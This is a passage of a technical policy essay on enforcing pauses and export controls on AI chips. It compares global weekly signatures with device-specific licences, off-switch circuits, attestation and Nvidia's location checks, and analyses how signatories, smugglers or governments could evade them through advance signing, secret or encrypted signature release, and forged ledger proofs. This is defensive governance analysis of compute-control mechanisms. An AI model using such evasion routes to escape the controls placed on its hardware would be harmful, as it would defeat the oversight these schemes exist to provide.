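If signatories use such numbers, they can sign next year's messages today. Five years of weekly BLS signatures would take about 12 kilobytes. A few messages signed in advance and published on time could keep the chips running through an outage at one of the signatories. But a secret stock of these messages would let its holder ignore a pause.

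Even if each new message included the previous week's signature, the three signatories could produce five years of messages in one sitting. Drand's oldest network links its rounds in this way, and drand (2023) acknowledges that anyone with enough key shares could privately compute all its future rounds much faster than the network publishes them.

Including an unpredictable public value in each message does prevent signing in advance, because the signatories cannot sign a message until they know what it contains. The value could be the hash of a recent ledger entry, which is a short fingerprint of that entry, or the latest output of a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values on a fixed schedule.

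But the chip must be able to check that the value is genuine. Otherwise the signatories could make up "random" values for the next five years and sign them all today. To check a beacon's output, the chip would verify the beacon's own signature, so it would need another built-in public key. This gives the beacon's operators some power over the chips. If enough of them colluded, they could reveal future values to the signatories. If the beacon stopped, the signatories could not produce a valid message even if they all wanted to. To check a ledger hash, the chip would need a proof of publication. Kaptchuk and colleagues note that on many blockchains secured by costly computation, forging such a proof is expensive but possible.

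Random values also have no natural order, so each message would still need an epoch number for the counter. A random value shows only the earliest date someone could have signed the message. A chip without a clock would still accept an old message with an old random value, so the company with 1,000 chips in boxes would be no worse off.

### A working example: drand

Drand is a working randomness beacon in which a group issues one signature for everybody. Its operator, the League of Entropy, is a coalition of 15 independent organizations, according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*. A Swiss association based in Zug now looks after the League and the software, as Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* explains.

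Quicknet, the most relevant network here, went live on 23 August 2023. Every three seconds, its members sign the current round number with a threshold BLS signature. The signature is 48 bytes long, the public key is 96 bytes, and the random value is a hash of the signature. When the launch was announced, the threshold was 12 of 22 servers. In an example from drand's *Our HTTP API*, the complete output for round 42 is the number 42 and one signature. Everyone who requests round 42 gets the same output, which they can fetch from several public servers and check themselves.

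drand's *Getting Started* lists two other public networks. One is the older network with linked rounds, which publishes every 30 seconds. The other, evmnet, uses BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation called insecure, while quicknet uses BLS12-381.

drand's *Security Model* describes what happens if attackers break into the servers. With fewer key shares than the threshold, they learn nothing about future values. With enough shares, they can compute every future value but cannot change any of them. For a chip that used drand's output as its epoch value, such a theft would make the values predictable again, and the signatories could once more sign years ahead. Drand recommends issuing new shares often, even to the same members, so that an attacker cannot slowly collect enough old ones.

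League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime for the 90 days up to 28 February 2026. Quicknet produces 201,600 signatures a week, while a global signature with weekly epochs needs one, so signing jointly and on schedule should be technically feasible. But drand's servers sign automatically, and their operators have little reason to refuse. The signatories of a global signature would have to decide each week whether the world's AI chips should keep running, under pressure from governments and companies.

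The signatories should also not copy how drand recovers from an outage. If too few servers are available, the network halts, and once enough return, they produce all the missed rounds as fast as they can. Signatories who did the same after a year-long pause would publish 52 extra messages, which owners could save for the next pause. Numbering the messages consecutively instead of by calendar week would be safer. If the last message before the pause was number 148, the first one after it would be number 149, however long the pause lasted.

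## Device keys, one-time numbers and identity checks

A global signature can be short, and the signatories need to issue it only once a week, because it contains no information about the chips that will use it. Most published designs include that information because they are meant to keep chips working for some owners and stop them for others, which a rule that treats every chip alike cannot do.

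### Licences for approved owners

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes offline licensing for a government that restricts sales of advanced chips and wants the restriction to hold after the chips leave the factory. He wanted approved owners to barely notice the mechanism and everyone else to find the chips as hard as possible to use. Two earlier groups of researchers had proposed offline licensing in outline. It is "offline" because the owner can carry the licence to the chip, which therefore needs no internet connection.

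The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs a licence for each chip. A chip accepts only a licence with its own identity number and a licence number higher than any it has used.

The check was attractive in 2024 because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated that a working prototype would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that manufacturers could put it on both new chips and those already sold within a year. Building the same check into hardware would take two to four years. He also thought manufacturers would have a commercial incentive, because governments that could stop licensed chips later might let manufacturers sell them to customers whom the export rules would otherwise exclude. A global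 signature does not offer this incentive, because a government could not stop those customers' chips without stopping everyone's.

The firmware design has a single point of failure. If one signed release contains a flaw, an owner who stays on that release can exploit it indefinitely.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from the firmware into thousands of separate circuits. Each of these "security blocks" is a small, independent circuit that checks for permission and also does a simple job the chip needs to work, such as routing packets of data to the left or right. When its permission runs out, the block stops doing that job. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's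 H100.

Every block obtains permission in the same way:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number of 128 bits.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs each nonce it approves and sends back the signatures, which are the licences.
4. The block checks the signature against its own nonce, using a public key wired permanently into the circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

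Nonces prevent licences from being reused, and they require no clock or permanent counter. Once a block has used a licence, it moves on to a new nonce that the old licence does not match. Restarting the chip does not help the owner, because the allowance resets to zero and the block requests a new licence with a new nonce. Owners also cannot stockpile licences if each block keeps only its latest nonce, because they can then hold at most one unused licence per block. The company that stored 1,000 chips and a year of global messages could run the chips through a pause, but with Petrie's blocks it would need someone to sign new nonces during the pause.

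The cost is neutrality. Leaving aside the allowance and the counter, the two acceptance rules are:

Global signature: A(m, t, d) = 1 if m is a valid signature on t.

Embedded off-switch: A(m, t, d) = 1 if m is a valid signature on the nonce in d.

Each licence works for only one block, so the authorizer can stop a chip by not answering its requests.

The authorizer may not know which chip it is stopping, because a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that generated it. An approved owner could submit nonces from a smuggler's chips along with its own, and the licences would work on the smuggler's chips. The authorizer would have to notice that an owner with 1,000 registered chips was asking for more licences than 1,000 chips can use. Petrie suggests a variant for blocks without a random number generator, in which the nonce is a unique block number followed by a count of the licences used.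 With this variant, the authorizer can see which block each request comes from, provided it has a register that matches blocks to owners.

Petrie leaves open who should make the decisions, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. He also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, to protect against theft. However, if licences are device-specific and three governments must all sign each one, any one of them can switch off a rival's chips by refusing to sign for those chips alone. Under Buterin's rule, a single signatory can also stop a rival's chips, but only by stopping its own as well. Petrie's batch keys, described earlier, would also let the authorizer stop a whole batch at once.

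### Two billion licences a day

To show that nonces would practically never repeat, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. That gives

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000 licences a day,

or 730 billion a year. Over five years the total is about 3.65 trillion. Petrie's paper has 36 trillion, apparently a slip by a factor of ten, which makes no practical difference. Even with his larger figure, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

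Three bodies that each sign one global message a week produce 156 signatures a year. The off-switch needs more than four billion times as many, or about 23,000 every second. Computers can manage this, as the signatures would come to about 128 gigabytes a day at 64 bytes each, which is little for a large internet service. The greater difference is in how the signatories can protect their keys. A body that signs once a week can keep its private key in a vault, disconnected from any network, and bring officials together to use it, but one that signs 23,000 times a second must keep the key in constant use on machines that receive requests from all over the world.

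The chips also have to send data out, whereas a chip waiting for a global signature only has to receive data. Petrie expects about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request and concedes that this may worry the operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks, because stolen information could leave disguised as random numbers.

The table below compares the designs for a million chips. The first three rows assume a single authorizer, and the first also assumes that a licence lasts a week.

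| Design | Signatures a year | What stops reuse | Can the issuer refuse one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licences | 52 million | Stored licence number | Yes |
| Embedded off-switch | 730 billion | Nonce | Yes |
| One signed tree of all nonces, twice a day | 730 | Nonce | Yes |
| Global signature, three bodies, weekly | 156 | Stored epoch number | No |

### One signature over everybody's nonces

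The third row of the table looks like a way to have both advantages. The authorizer could collect the nonces of all the chips, compress them into one short value and sign only that. The usual tool for this is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and carries on until a single hash, the root, remains. For four chips with nonces n₁ to n₄, and a hash function H:

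h₁ = H(n₁), h₂ = H(n₂), h₃ = H(n₃), h₄ = H(n₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The authorizer proves to the third chip that its nonce is in the tree by sending it the signed root, h₄ and h₁₂. The chip computes h₃ from its own nonce, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result is the signed root. Finding a false path to the same root is infeasible. Even a tree of a billion nonces has only 30 levels, so each block would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, plus the signature.

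Now everyone receives the same signed root, and the authorizer can publish it. But if the authorizer builds the tree from only n₁, n₂ and n₄, there is still one root and one signature. The first, second and fourth chips run because their nonces are in the tree, while the third has no path to the root and stops. The authorizer has singled out a chip with a message that looks global. Outsiders cannot detect the omission from the root, because a hash does not reveal what is missing. The third chip's owner would notice, but would have to prove that the request had arrived on time.

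A more elaborate rule could require a proof that the tree contains every nonce on a public ledger. An authorizer then couldn't leave out a chip without making the whole tree invalid, but whoever decided which nonces entered the ledger could still leave one out.

Further refinement will not remove the problem, because a nonce proves that a permission is new by tying it to a number the chip has just produced. That number differs between chips, so someone has to put each chip's number into the permission. A signature on "epoch 148" contains no list of chips, so no chip can be left out of it. A global scheme therefore has to prevent reuse with clocks or counters, which have their own weaknesses.

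A global-signature design could still use Petrie's hardware. The off-switch resists physical attack because it has thousands of separate locks, and each could check a shared weekly signature as well as one made for a single chip. Each lock would need its own permanent record of the last epoch, and the one-time bits in Petrie's licence-counting variant would be more than enough for this.

### Keys that the chip has but the rule ignores

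Device identity is useful for much besides licensing, so compliant chips would probably have per-device keys anyway. These keys do not by themselves break the scheme, because the weekly check described earlier does not use them. The check would give the same answers if somebody swapped the secret keys of two chips.

The keys make it much easier to introduce a discriminating rule later. Suppose a firmware update added the condition "and this chip is not on the attached list". On chips with a protected key, the condition would work immediately, without a hardware change. If the chips had no reliable identity, owners could escape the list by changing a serial number. Petrie makes a similar point about offline licences, which fail if the identity number is easy to modify. The keys would also let someone encrypt a permission so that only favoured chips could read it.

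Designers who want neutrality might therefore leave the keys out, but they would lose attestation. As Petrie describes it, the chip gathers information about itself and signs it with its device key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys. A regulator can use this to confirm that a chip has installed new firmware and can no longer return to the old version. Governments that distrusted each other would want this evidence that the chips in a rival's data centre were running the agreed firmware. Leaving out the key would also not guarantee anonymity, because a chip can have an identity that nobody programmed into it. Petrie mentions physical unclonable functions, which are circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into a secret unique to each chip.

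Some of Petrie's backup designs need per-device secrets. He worries that quantum computers or new mathematics could break the signature method, so he proposes that some blocks use symmetric encryption, where the same secret key both creates and checks a licence. If all chips shared one such key, a thief who extracted it from a single chip could authorize every chip. Each block therefore needs its own key, and the authorizer must prepare a separate licence for each.

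Another backup uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and the nonce specifies which 50 of them a licence must contain. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. This would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year with an enforced delay of one second per attempt. This design, too, works only for one block at a time.

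The cryptographic warnings of December 2026 make such backups more attractive, but a global signature cannot use them without becoming device-specific. It would have to use several different public-key methods instead, preferably including some that quantum computers are not expected to break.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Group attestation seems to provide the evidence without identifying the device. Direct Anonymous Attestation, which cryptographers developed in the early 2000s for the security chips in personal computers, lets a device prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) extends this idea. Each device in a group has a different private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures. A signature shows that some member of the group made it, but normally nobody can tell which member, or whether two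 signatures came from the same one.

With this method, a compliant chip could prove to an inspector that it was running the agreed firmware, and the inspector would learn nothing that could be used to target an order at that chip. But if an attacker extracts one private key and publishes it, anyone can pretend to be a genuine chip, so the group needs a way to expel that key.

EPID does this with revocation lists. Each signature includes a pair of values, B and K = Bᶠ, where f is the device's secret. B is usually random, so the pairs from one device look unrelated. One kind of list contains leaked secrets. For each f on it, a verifier can compute Bᶠ using the signature's B and reject the signature if the result equals K. Another kind is more important here because it works even when nobody knows f. The group's manager adds the pair from a suspicious signature to the list. From then on, every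 device that signs must add a zero-knowledge proof that its secret did not produce the listed pair. The device that made the suspicious signature cannot give that proof.

An authority could thus exclude a chip it had never identified, because a single attestation collected from a rival's data centre would be enough to put the chip that made it on the revocation list. This does not matter for a global signature as long as attestation only informs inspectors. If chips had to pass an attestation check before receiving the weekly message, or before running, the revocation list would become a list of chips to shut down. An entire group can also be revoked at once, so a manufacturer that put one country's order into a separate group would recreate the problem of batch keys.

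### Location checks in late 2026

Companies and lawmakers are moving towards mechanisms based on device identity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and said that it now covered more than 100,000 data centre chips.

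Nvidia's location-tracking system judges where a chip is from data reported by the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and timing cannot show who is using a rented chip. Only Nvidia's two newest chip families support the attestation the tool relies on. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a provider that declined.

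Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to check where chips are, not to disable them. But an authority that wanted to refuse licences to particular chips would first need a reliable list of chips, their locations and their operators, and Fleet Intelligence helps produce one.

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and it passed its committee by 42 votes to 0, according to the Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the end of the committee stage to 26 March 2026 and estimates that implementing the law would cost $12 million up to 2031. One supporter, quoted by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the purpose was "denying our adversaries access to computing power".

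The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

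*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is almost the reverse of a global signature. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, and to keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The mechanisms could be on-site audits, statements by trusted companies or timed signals from the chips. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. The amendment would therefore create a system for finding particular chips, but it explicitly does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip works).

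By early December the bill was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip export measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and that Congress was expected to release the final text within days. The location requirement could still change before then.

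If the requirement passes, chips for export will increasingly have a protected identity and a way to report it. Any global signature added later would then be on chips that could already be targeted individually, and foreign governments would need to be convinced that the signature was separate from the targeting mechanism.

### Stolen, smuggled and missing chips

Supporters of device-specific control are trying to solve a real problem. On the day Scott announced his support, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang maintained that his company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Scott's opening statement also listed intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls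 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Petrie describes how licences would help. A stolen chip would stop working when its current licence ran out. A smuggler would have to lie to the regulator in every new application. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop licensing those chips without having to locate them.

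The main opponent in Petrie's later paper is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to use at least 10,000 chips without permission. Suppose it steals 10,000 of the world's million chips. With licences that last half a day, the authorizer could stop the stolen chips within about twelve hours of identifying them. With a global signature, the signatories could stop them only by stopping the other 990,000 as well. They would be very unlikely to do that over a theft, so the project could run its chips on the public weekly message for years.

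A country that broke a treaty would have the same advantage. If it expelled the inspectors and began training a forbidden system on compliant chips, the other members could not withhold permission from it alone. They would have to choose between a worldwide shutdown and ordinary pressure, such as sanctions, which might work too slowly. Device-specific licences are better for everyday enforcement, when most owners obey the rules and a few do not.

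They would work less well against the other two routes on Scott's list, because a licence controls a chip rather than the person using it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the authorizer must first find out who the real user is, and refusing to license those chips would also cut off the provider's other customers. Intermediaries can give false names to a licensing office much as they can to an exporter. Inspections help only if they come as a surprise, which the Chip Security Act does not guarantee. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version required only "periodic" audits, so owners might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

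A global signature works best in the emergency Buterin designed it for. During a pause, the stolen chips receive no new message, so they stop with all the others, except any that still have unused messages. Nobody has to know where the stolen chips are or that they were stolen. A licensing authority could achieve the same by refusing everyone, but it could always choose to refuse only some.

That option is why the two aims conflict. The authorizer disables a thief's chips and a rival's chips in the same way, and no cryptographic test can distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to decide which is which. A government that feared being cut off would have to trust that person's judgment or insist on a share in the decision. Letting any of several states issue licences, as Aarne and Petrie suggested, protects a country against a hostile issuer, but it also makes the scheme less effective against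 smuggling, because a state that wanted the smuggled chips could license them itself.

Putting both mechanisms into one chip does not solve the problem either. If the chip needs both a global signature and a device-specific licence, the licensing authority can shut down any chip it chooses. If either one is enough, the authority can exempt chips it favours from a pause, which Buterin wanted to rule out, and stolen chips can still run on the global signature the rest of the time.

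## Secret or selective release of the signature, and proof of publication

During a pause, the signatories should sign nothing. But they could sign the weekly message as usual, announce that they had not, and give the signatures only to friendly governments and companies. Every compliant chip would still apply the same rule and accept the same signed message, but only the recipients' chips would keep running, because no one else would have it. This would break the premise that everyone has access to the signed message.

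The signatories could favor their friends without declaring a pause. Suppose the chips have trusted clocks and each weekly message expires on a Monday. If the signatories gave each message to their friends at the start of its week but didn't publish it until Saturday, everyone else could use their chips only two days a week.

Although Buterin requires all three signatures, one of the three bodies may be able to carry out the deception alone. Suppose two of them publish their signatures for the week and expect the third to follow. The third announces that it will not sign and that the world's chips must therefore stop. It then signs in secret and combines its signature with the two published ones, which gives it a complete message that nobody else has. A signatory can therefore stop its rivals' chips while keeping its own running, unless something prevents it from using its own signature in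 secret. The other two could withhold their signatures from the next week on, but whoever reveals a signature last always has this opportunity.

### One leak frees everyone

The natural reply is that such a secret would be hard to keep, because one leaked copy would let everyone run. If n recipients each leak with probability p, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

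The result depends heavily on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are:

| Recipients | Chance that each leaks in a given week | Chance of a leak in that week | Chance of any leak in a 52-week pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 23% |

Even a leak would help the excluded owners less than the last column suggests, because one message gives them only one week of work. With five very loyal recipients, about 0.25 leaks are expected in a year, so the favoured owners would probably keep their advantage for the whole pause. It is also optimistic to assume that recipients act independently, because the signatories would choose people they trusted, and people who work for the same government tend to keep quiet for the same reasons.

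However, a leaked signature would also be evidence, because anyone could check that all three bodies had signed a message for a week in which they claimed to have signed nothing. If the message contained an unpredictable epoch value, the bodies could not claim that the signature had been stolen from an old stock.

Secret messages could leave a trace in the chips as well. If chips accept only consecutively numbered messages and the last public one before the pause was number 148, a chip that has since used twelve secret messages will have 160 in its permanent counter. An inspector who could read that counter would know somebody had released messages in secret. The favoured owners would have to keep inspectors away from these chips, perhaps by claiming to have lost them.

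### Stockpiles and encrypted deliveries

If epochs have plain numbers, conspiring signatories can sign for them in advance and hand over the whole stock of signatures once, long before anyone suspects that a pause is coming. They would then have to keep only one handover secret instead of 52, although a leak of the whole stock would let everyone run their chips throughout the pause. Unpredictable epoch values would prevent signing in advance.

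Encryption weakens the reply about leaks much more. If the chips have per-device keys, the signatories can encrypt the signature separately for each favoured chip. Data centre staff pass on a file they cannot read, and the chip decrypts the signature internally, checks it and starts work. A disloyal employee could leak the file, but it would be useless on any other chip. In the formula, n then counts only the few people who saw the signature before encryption, plus anyone able to extract it from a chip, instead of everyone who handles the message.

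In a neutral design, the chip should therefore accept only unencrypted messages, over a connection that its owner can monitor. The chip could also send anyone who asked a copy of the last message it accepted. Every operator of a favoured data centre would again be able to leak the signature, unless a firmware update changed how the chip received messages.

### Old firmware kept alive in secret

Aarne and Petrie describe a similar deception in an appendix to their report. In their system, each chip follows rules in its firmware. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every new version, and each version expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, every chip would lock, so some fraction of them can extend the life of the current version.

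This safety valve can be abused. If the approvers learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter version, one or a few of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

Aarne and Petrie discuss several remedies. Requiring more approvers for an extension makes a secret one harder to arrange. But if two of three approvers must agree to an extension, any two can refuse it and make demands of the third. Attestation could show which version each chip has loaded, but a government might run some chips in a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit.

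Aarne and Petrie's most technical suggestion is to restrict the approvers' equipment. Each approver's private key would be stored in a tamper-resistant processor, which would add a serial number or a time to everything it signed and keep a record of past signatures. It would not sign two updates or extensions with conflicting serial numbers or lifetimes. They leave the details to further research.

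With a global signature, the same equipment would expose a secret release only after the pause, when the friends had already gained their advantage. The device would have no conflict to detect during the release, because the signatories sign only one message for the week. But if the last message before the pause had serial number 148 and the first one after it had 161, everyone could see that the device had signed twelve messages in between. Rival governments would also need to confirm that the device had generated the key itself and that nobody had a copy elsewhere.

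### Making publication a condition

Buterin's optional proof of publication would take effect before the chips run, so the signatories could not start a friend's chips without showing everyone else the message that would start their chips too.

Cryptographers had already worked out this idea for another problem. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) studied computations in which several parties combine their private data and reveal only the result. The goal was to make these computations fair, so that either every party gets the result or none does. In the paper's example, an auction bidder who learned before the others that she had lost could break off, blame the network, and return with a bid just above the winning one. A signatory that privately completes a message has the same kind of advantage.

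An earlier theorem by Richard Cleve shows that no protocol can guarantee fairness for every computation if most of the parties may be dishonest, and secure processors alone do not change this. Choudhuri and colleagues get around the theorem by adding a public ledger. The practical version of their method works like this:

1. Each party runs the same program in a secure processor, and the processors use attestation to prove to one another that the program is genuine.
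2. Each party receives one share of a secret key and one share of a random number called the release token.
3. The parties jointly compute the result, but only in encrypted form.
4. They send one another their shares of the release token.
5. One of them combines the shares, posts the complete token on the ledger and obtains a proof of publication.
6. Each party gives its processor the token and the proof, and the processor decrypts the result.

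A dishonest party can collect the other shares in step 4 and withhold its own. But its processor will not decrypt the result until the complete token is on the ledger, where the others can copy it. The token must also appear within a fixed range of ledger entries, so that the dishonest party cannot wait until the others have stopped watching the ledger.

The method assumes that nobody can forge a proof of publication or remove an entry, that everyone can read the ledger, and that the secure processors work. If the assumption about the ledger fails, the parties lose fairness, but their data stay private and the result stays correct. Chips would be similarly protected, because an outsider who forged a proof of publication would still need the three signatures. A broken ledger would only let the signatories release messages secretly again.

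Choudhuri and colleagues built a prototype with Intel SGX, a protected area inside some Intel processors, and Bitcoin's public test network. The release token was 40 bytes long, the most arbitrary data a Bitcoin transaction could then carry. The processor accepted the token only when given six consecutive blocks, the first containing the token. The test network has worthless coins and easy computational puzzles, so the prototype showed that the steps worked together but did not test how expensive a forgery would be. Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a version without secure processors, based on a form of encryption that only a proof of publication can unlock, but known methods for this encryption were too inefficient to use.

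Kaptchuk and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, applied the idea to the protected device described earlier, which depends on a possibly hostile host computer. One of their examples is a device that decrypts confidential files only after the user has posted a record of the access on the ledger. The device cannot force the host to post the record, but it can refuse to decrypt the file without it.

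Their own prototype also used SGX and a private Bitcoin test network. Checking the proof took about half a millisecond. On the real Bitcoin network, the user would wait about 70 minutes for a block and the six blocks after it, which would matter little for a weekly message.

With this condition, the acceptance rule becomes:

A(m, π, t, d) = 1 if m is a valid signature on t and π proves that m is on the ledger.

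The rule is still non-discriminating, because one proof π works for every chip. But the ledger must contain the message itself. Many systems save space by recording only a document's hash, but a hash or an encrypted copy would prove that the message existed without letting anyone else use it. The proof must therefore show that the ledger entry is identical to the message.

### A log run by one operator

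A chip receives only the ledger data its owner provides and cannot compare it with the public version. Someone who could make a private copy of the ledger containing the secret message could therefore show that copy only to favoured chips.

Proving publication is easiest with a log that has a single operator. Certificate Transparency, which Google started, consists of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Each log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root. To check that an entry is in the log, a chip would need only the operator's public key, the signed root and the path from the entry to the root. Posting would be easy too. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest putting the data in a request for a free certificate from Let's Encrypt, which submits all its certificates to a public log.

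To make a private copy, the operator adds the secret message to a second tree and signs its root, which takes almost no effort. A government with authority over the operator could order it to do this, and a thief with the operator's key could do it alone. *Aquareum* (Homoliak and Szalachowski, 2020) calls this a fork attack. Each copy is internally consistent, so nobody can detect the fraud from one copy alone. Anyone with both signed roots could prove that the operator had cheated, but the favoured owners would have no reason to show theirs.

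A chip could require entries in several logs run by rivals. If it requires entries in k of n logs, a secret release needs the help of k operators, but any n − k + 1 operators can stop every chip by refusing to record the message. With three logs, all required, a secret release needs the help of all three operators, but any one of them can stop every chip. This would give the log operators almost as much power to impose a shutdown as the signatories have.

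Homoliak and Szalachowski propose a different remedy. A secure processor checks every update to the log, and the operator records a fingerprint of each new version on a public blockchain, so that only one version can be current. An AI chip would then also have to verify the blockchain record, so the protection would again depend on who can make a private copy of a blockchain.

### Ethereum's committee of 512

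Ethereum uses proof of stake, in which participants called validators deposit its currency, ETH, and sign new blocks. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the network can confiscate some or all of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. *EIP-8390* (Lion, 2026), a draft proposal for changing Ethereum, reports 901,505 active validators with deposits of about 42.3 million ETH.

A small device cannot check that many signatures. Ethereum therefore offers a protocol for light clients, programs that follow the blockchain without processing all of it. A light client relies on a random committee of 512 validators, which changes about every 27 hours. It accepts a block if two-thirds of the committee, or 342 members, sign the block's header, and a chip could apply the same test.

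*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) lists uniformly random selection among the assumptions that give the committee an honest supermajority. With random selection, someone who controlled half of all validators would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting 342 seats on a given committee by chance. But random selection does not stop anyone from bribing or threatening the members after their selection.

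The members would also risk no deposit, because Ethereum has no slashing rule for the committee's signatures. Lion points out that a corrupt committee could sign a header for a chain that does not exist and lose nothing. To get a private copy, someone would therefore have to pay 342 members whatever they would accept, or coerce them. If 342 independent people each had a 1% chance of talking, the chance of a leak would be 97%. However, one company can run many validators, so far fewer people might need to know.

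A single corrupt committee could be enough for a whole pause. Each committee vouches for the next, and Kissling (2024) warns in *EIP-7657* that a dishonest supermajority could take over this authority for future periods. The false header would name a new committee whose keys the attackers held. A chip that accepted that header would follow the private chain from then on, and the attackers would need no further help from real validators.

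Kissling proposed slashing committee members who sign contradictory headers, but the proposal is now officially stagnant. It would have put at most 512 × 32 = 16,384 ETH at risk, and the penalty could come only after the attack. It also spared validators who signed only the false chain, to protect those who had followed it by mistake. A bribed member could therefore avoid the penalty by skipping its honest duties for a day. *Unconditionally Safe Light Client* (2024) also objects that the committee's deposits are negligible compared with those of all the validators.

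### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Lion wants to abolish the committee because light clients can now check the votes of all validators through a short proof. One graphics processor can produce such a proof in under seven minutes, and a light client can verify it in milliseconds. To reverse a block that the full validator set has finalized, two-thirds of the validators would have to contradict their own votes, and a third of all deposits, about 14 million ETH, could be slashed. That is about 860 times the amount at stake under Kissling's proposal.

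For an AI chip this would be a large improvement, since 342 validators could no longer make a private copy. But the proof only compresses the evidence that enough validators voted for a block containing the message. It cannot rule out that they also voted for another block, or show that the public ever saw this one. A large enough coalition could therefore still make a private copy with a valid proof.

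The short proof could even protect the members of that coalition. Slashing a validator requires its two conflicting signatures, and the proof does not contain individual signatures. A leaked proof would show that many validators had cheated, but would not by itself identify them.

Large deposits also don't guarantee that cheating is expensive. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in which validators first register their willingness to cheat in a public program on the blockchain. Registering is not an offence, so it costs them nothing. If enough validators register by the deadline, they sign conflicting blocks; otherwise they do nothing. Because the same validators would have to process the penalty, they can keep the evidence off the blockchain until they have withdrawn their deposits.

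Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that joining is rational for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits. Their idealized model requires a larger coalition than creating conflicting blocks does, and it ignores the fall in the currency's value that an attack might cause. Courts or the wider community could also punish the attackers. A public sign-up would be a poor way to organize a secret release, because everyone could see it. But governments with authority over large validators could coordinate privately, and the 14 million ETH would not necessarily deter them.

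### Proof of work

In Bitcoin, which has no committee or deposits, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle for each new block, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The proof of publication is a short run of solved blocks. Anyone can forge this proof by solving the blocks privately, but doing so is expensive.

Kaptchuk and colleagues estimate the cost of forgery from the block rewards the forger gives up, since the same work cannot count for both the public chain and a private one. When the reward was 12.5 bitcoins per block, forging seven blocks cost 87.5 bitcoins. The reward has since halved twice, to 3.125 bitcoins, so the same forgery now costs about 22 bitcoins. In July 2017, Choudhuri and colleagues put the cost at about $28,000 per block, or roughly $200,000 for seven.

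That would deter someone who wanted to run a few chips, but not a government with a large data centre. If an hour of work by one AI chip is worth $2, a week of work by 100,000 chips is worth about $34 million. Kaptchuk and colleagues noticed that an attacker could spread the cost of one forgery over many devices, and suggested limiting how many ledger entries a device would accept from a single block. This limit would not help here, because one entry with the global signature works for every favoured chip.

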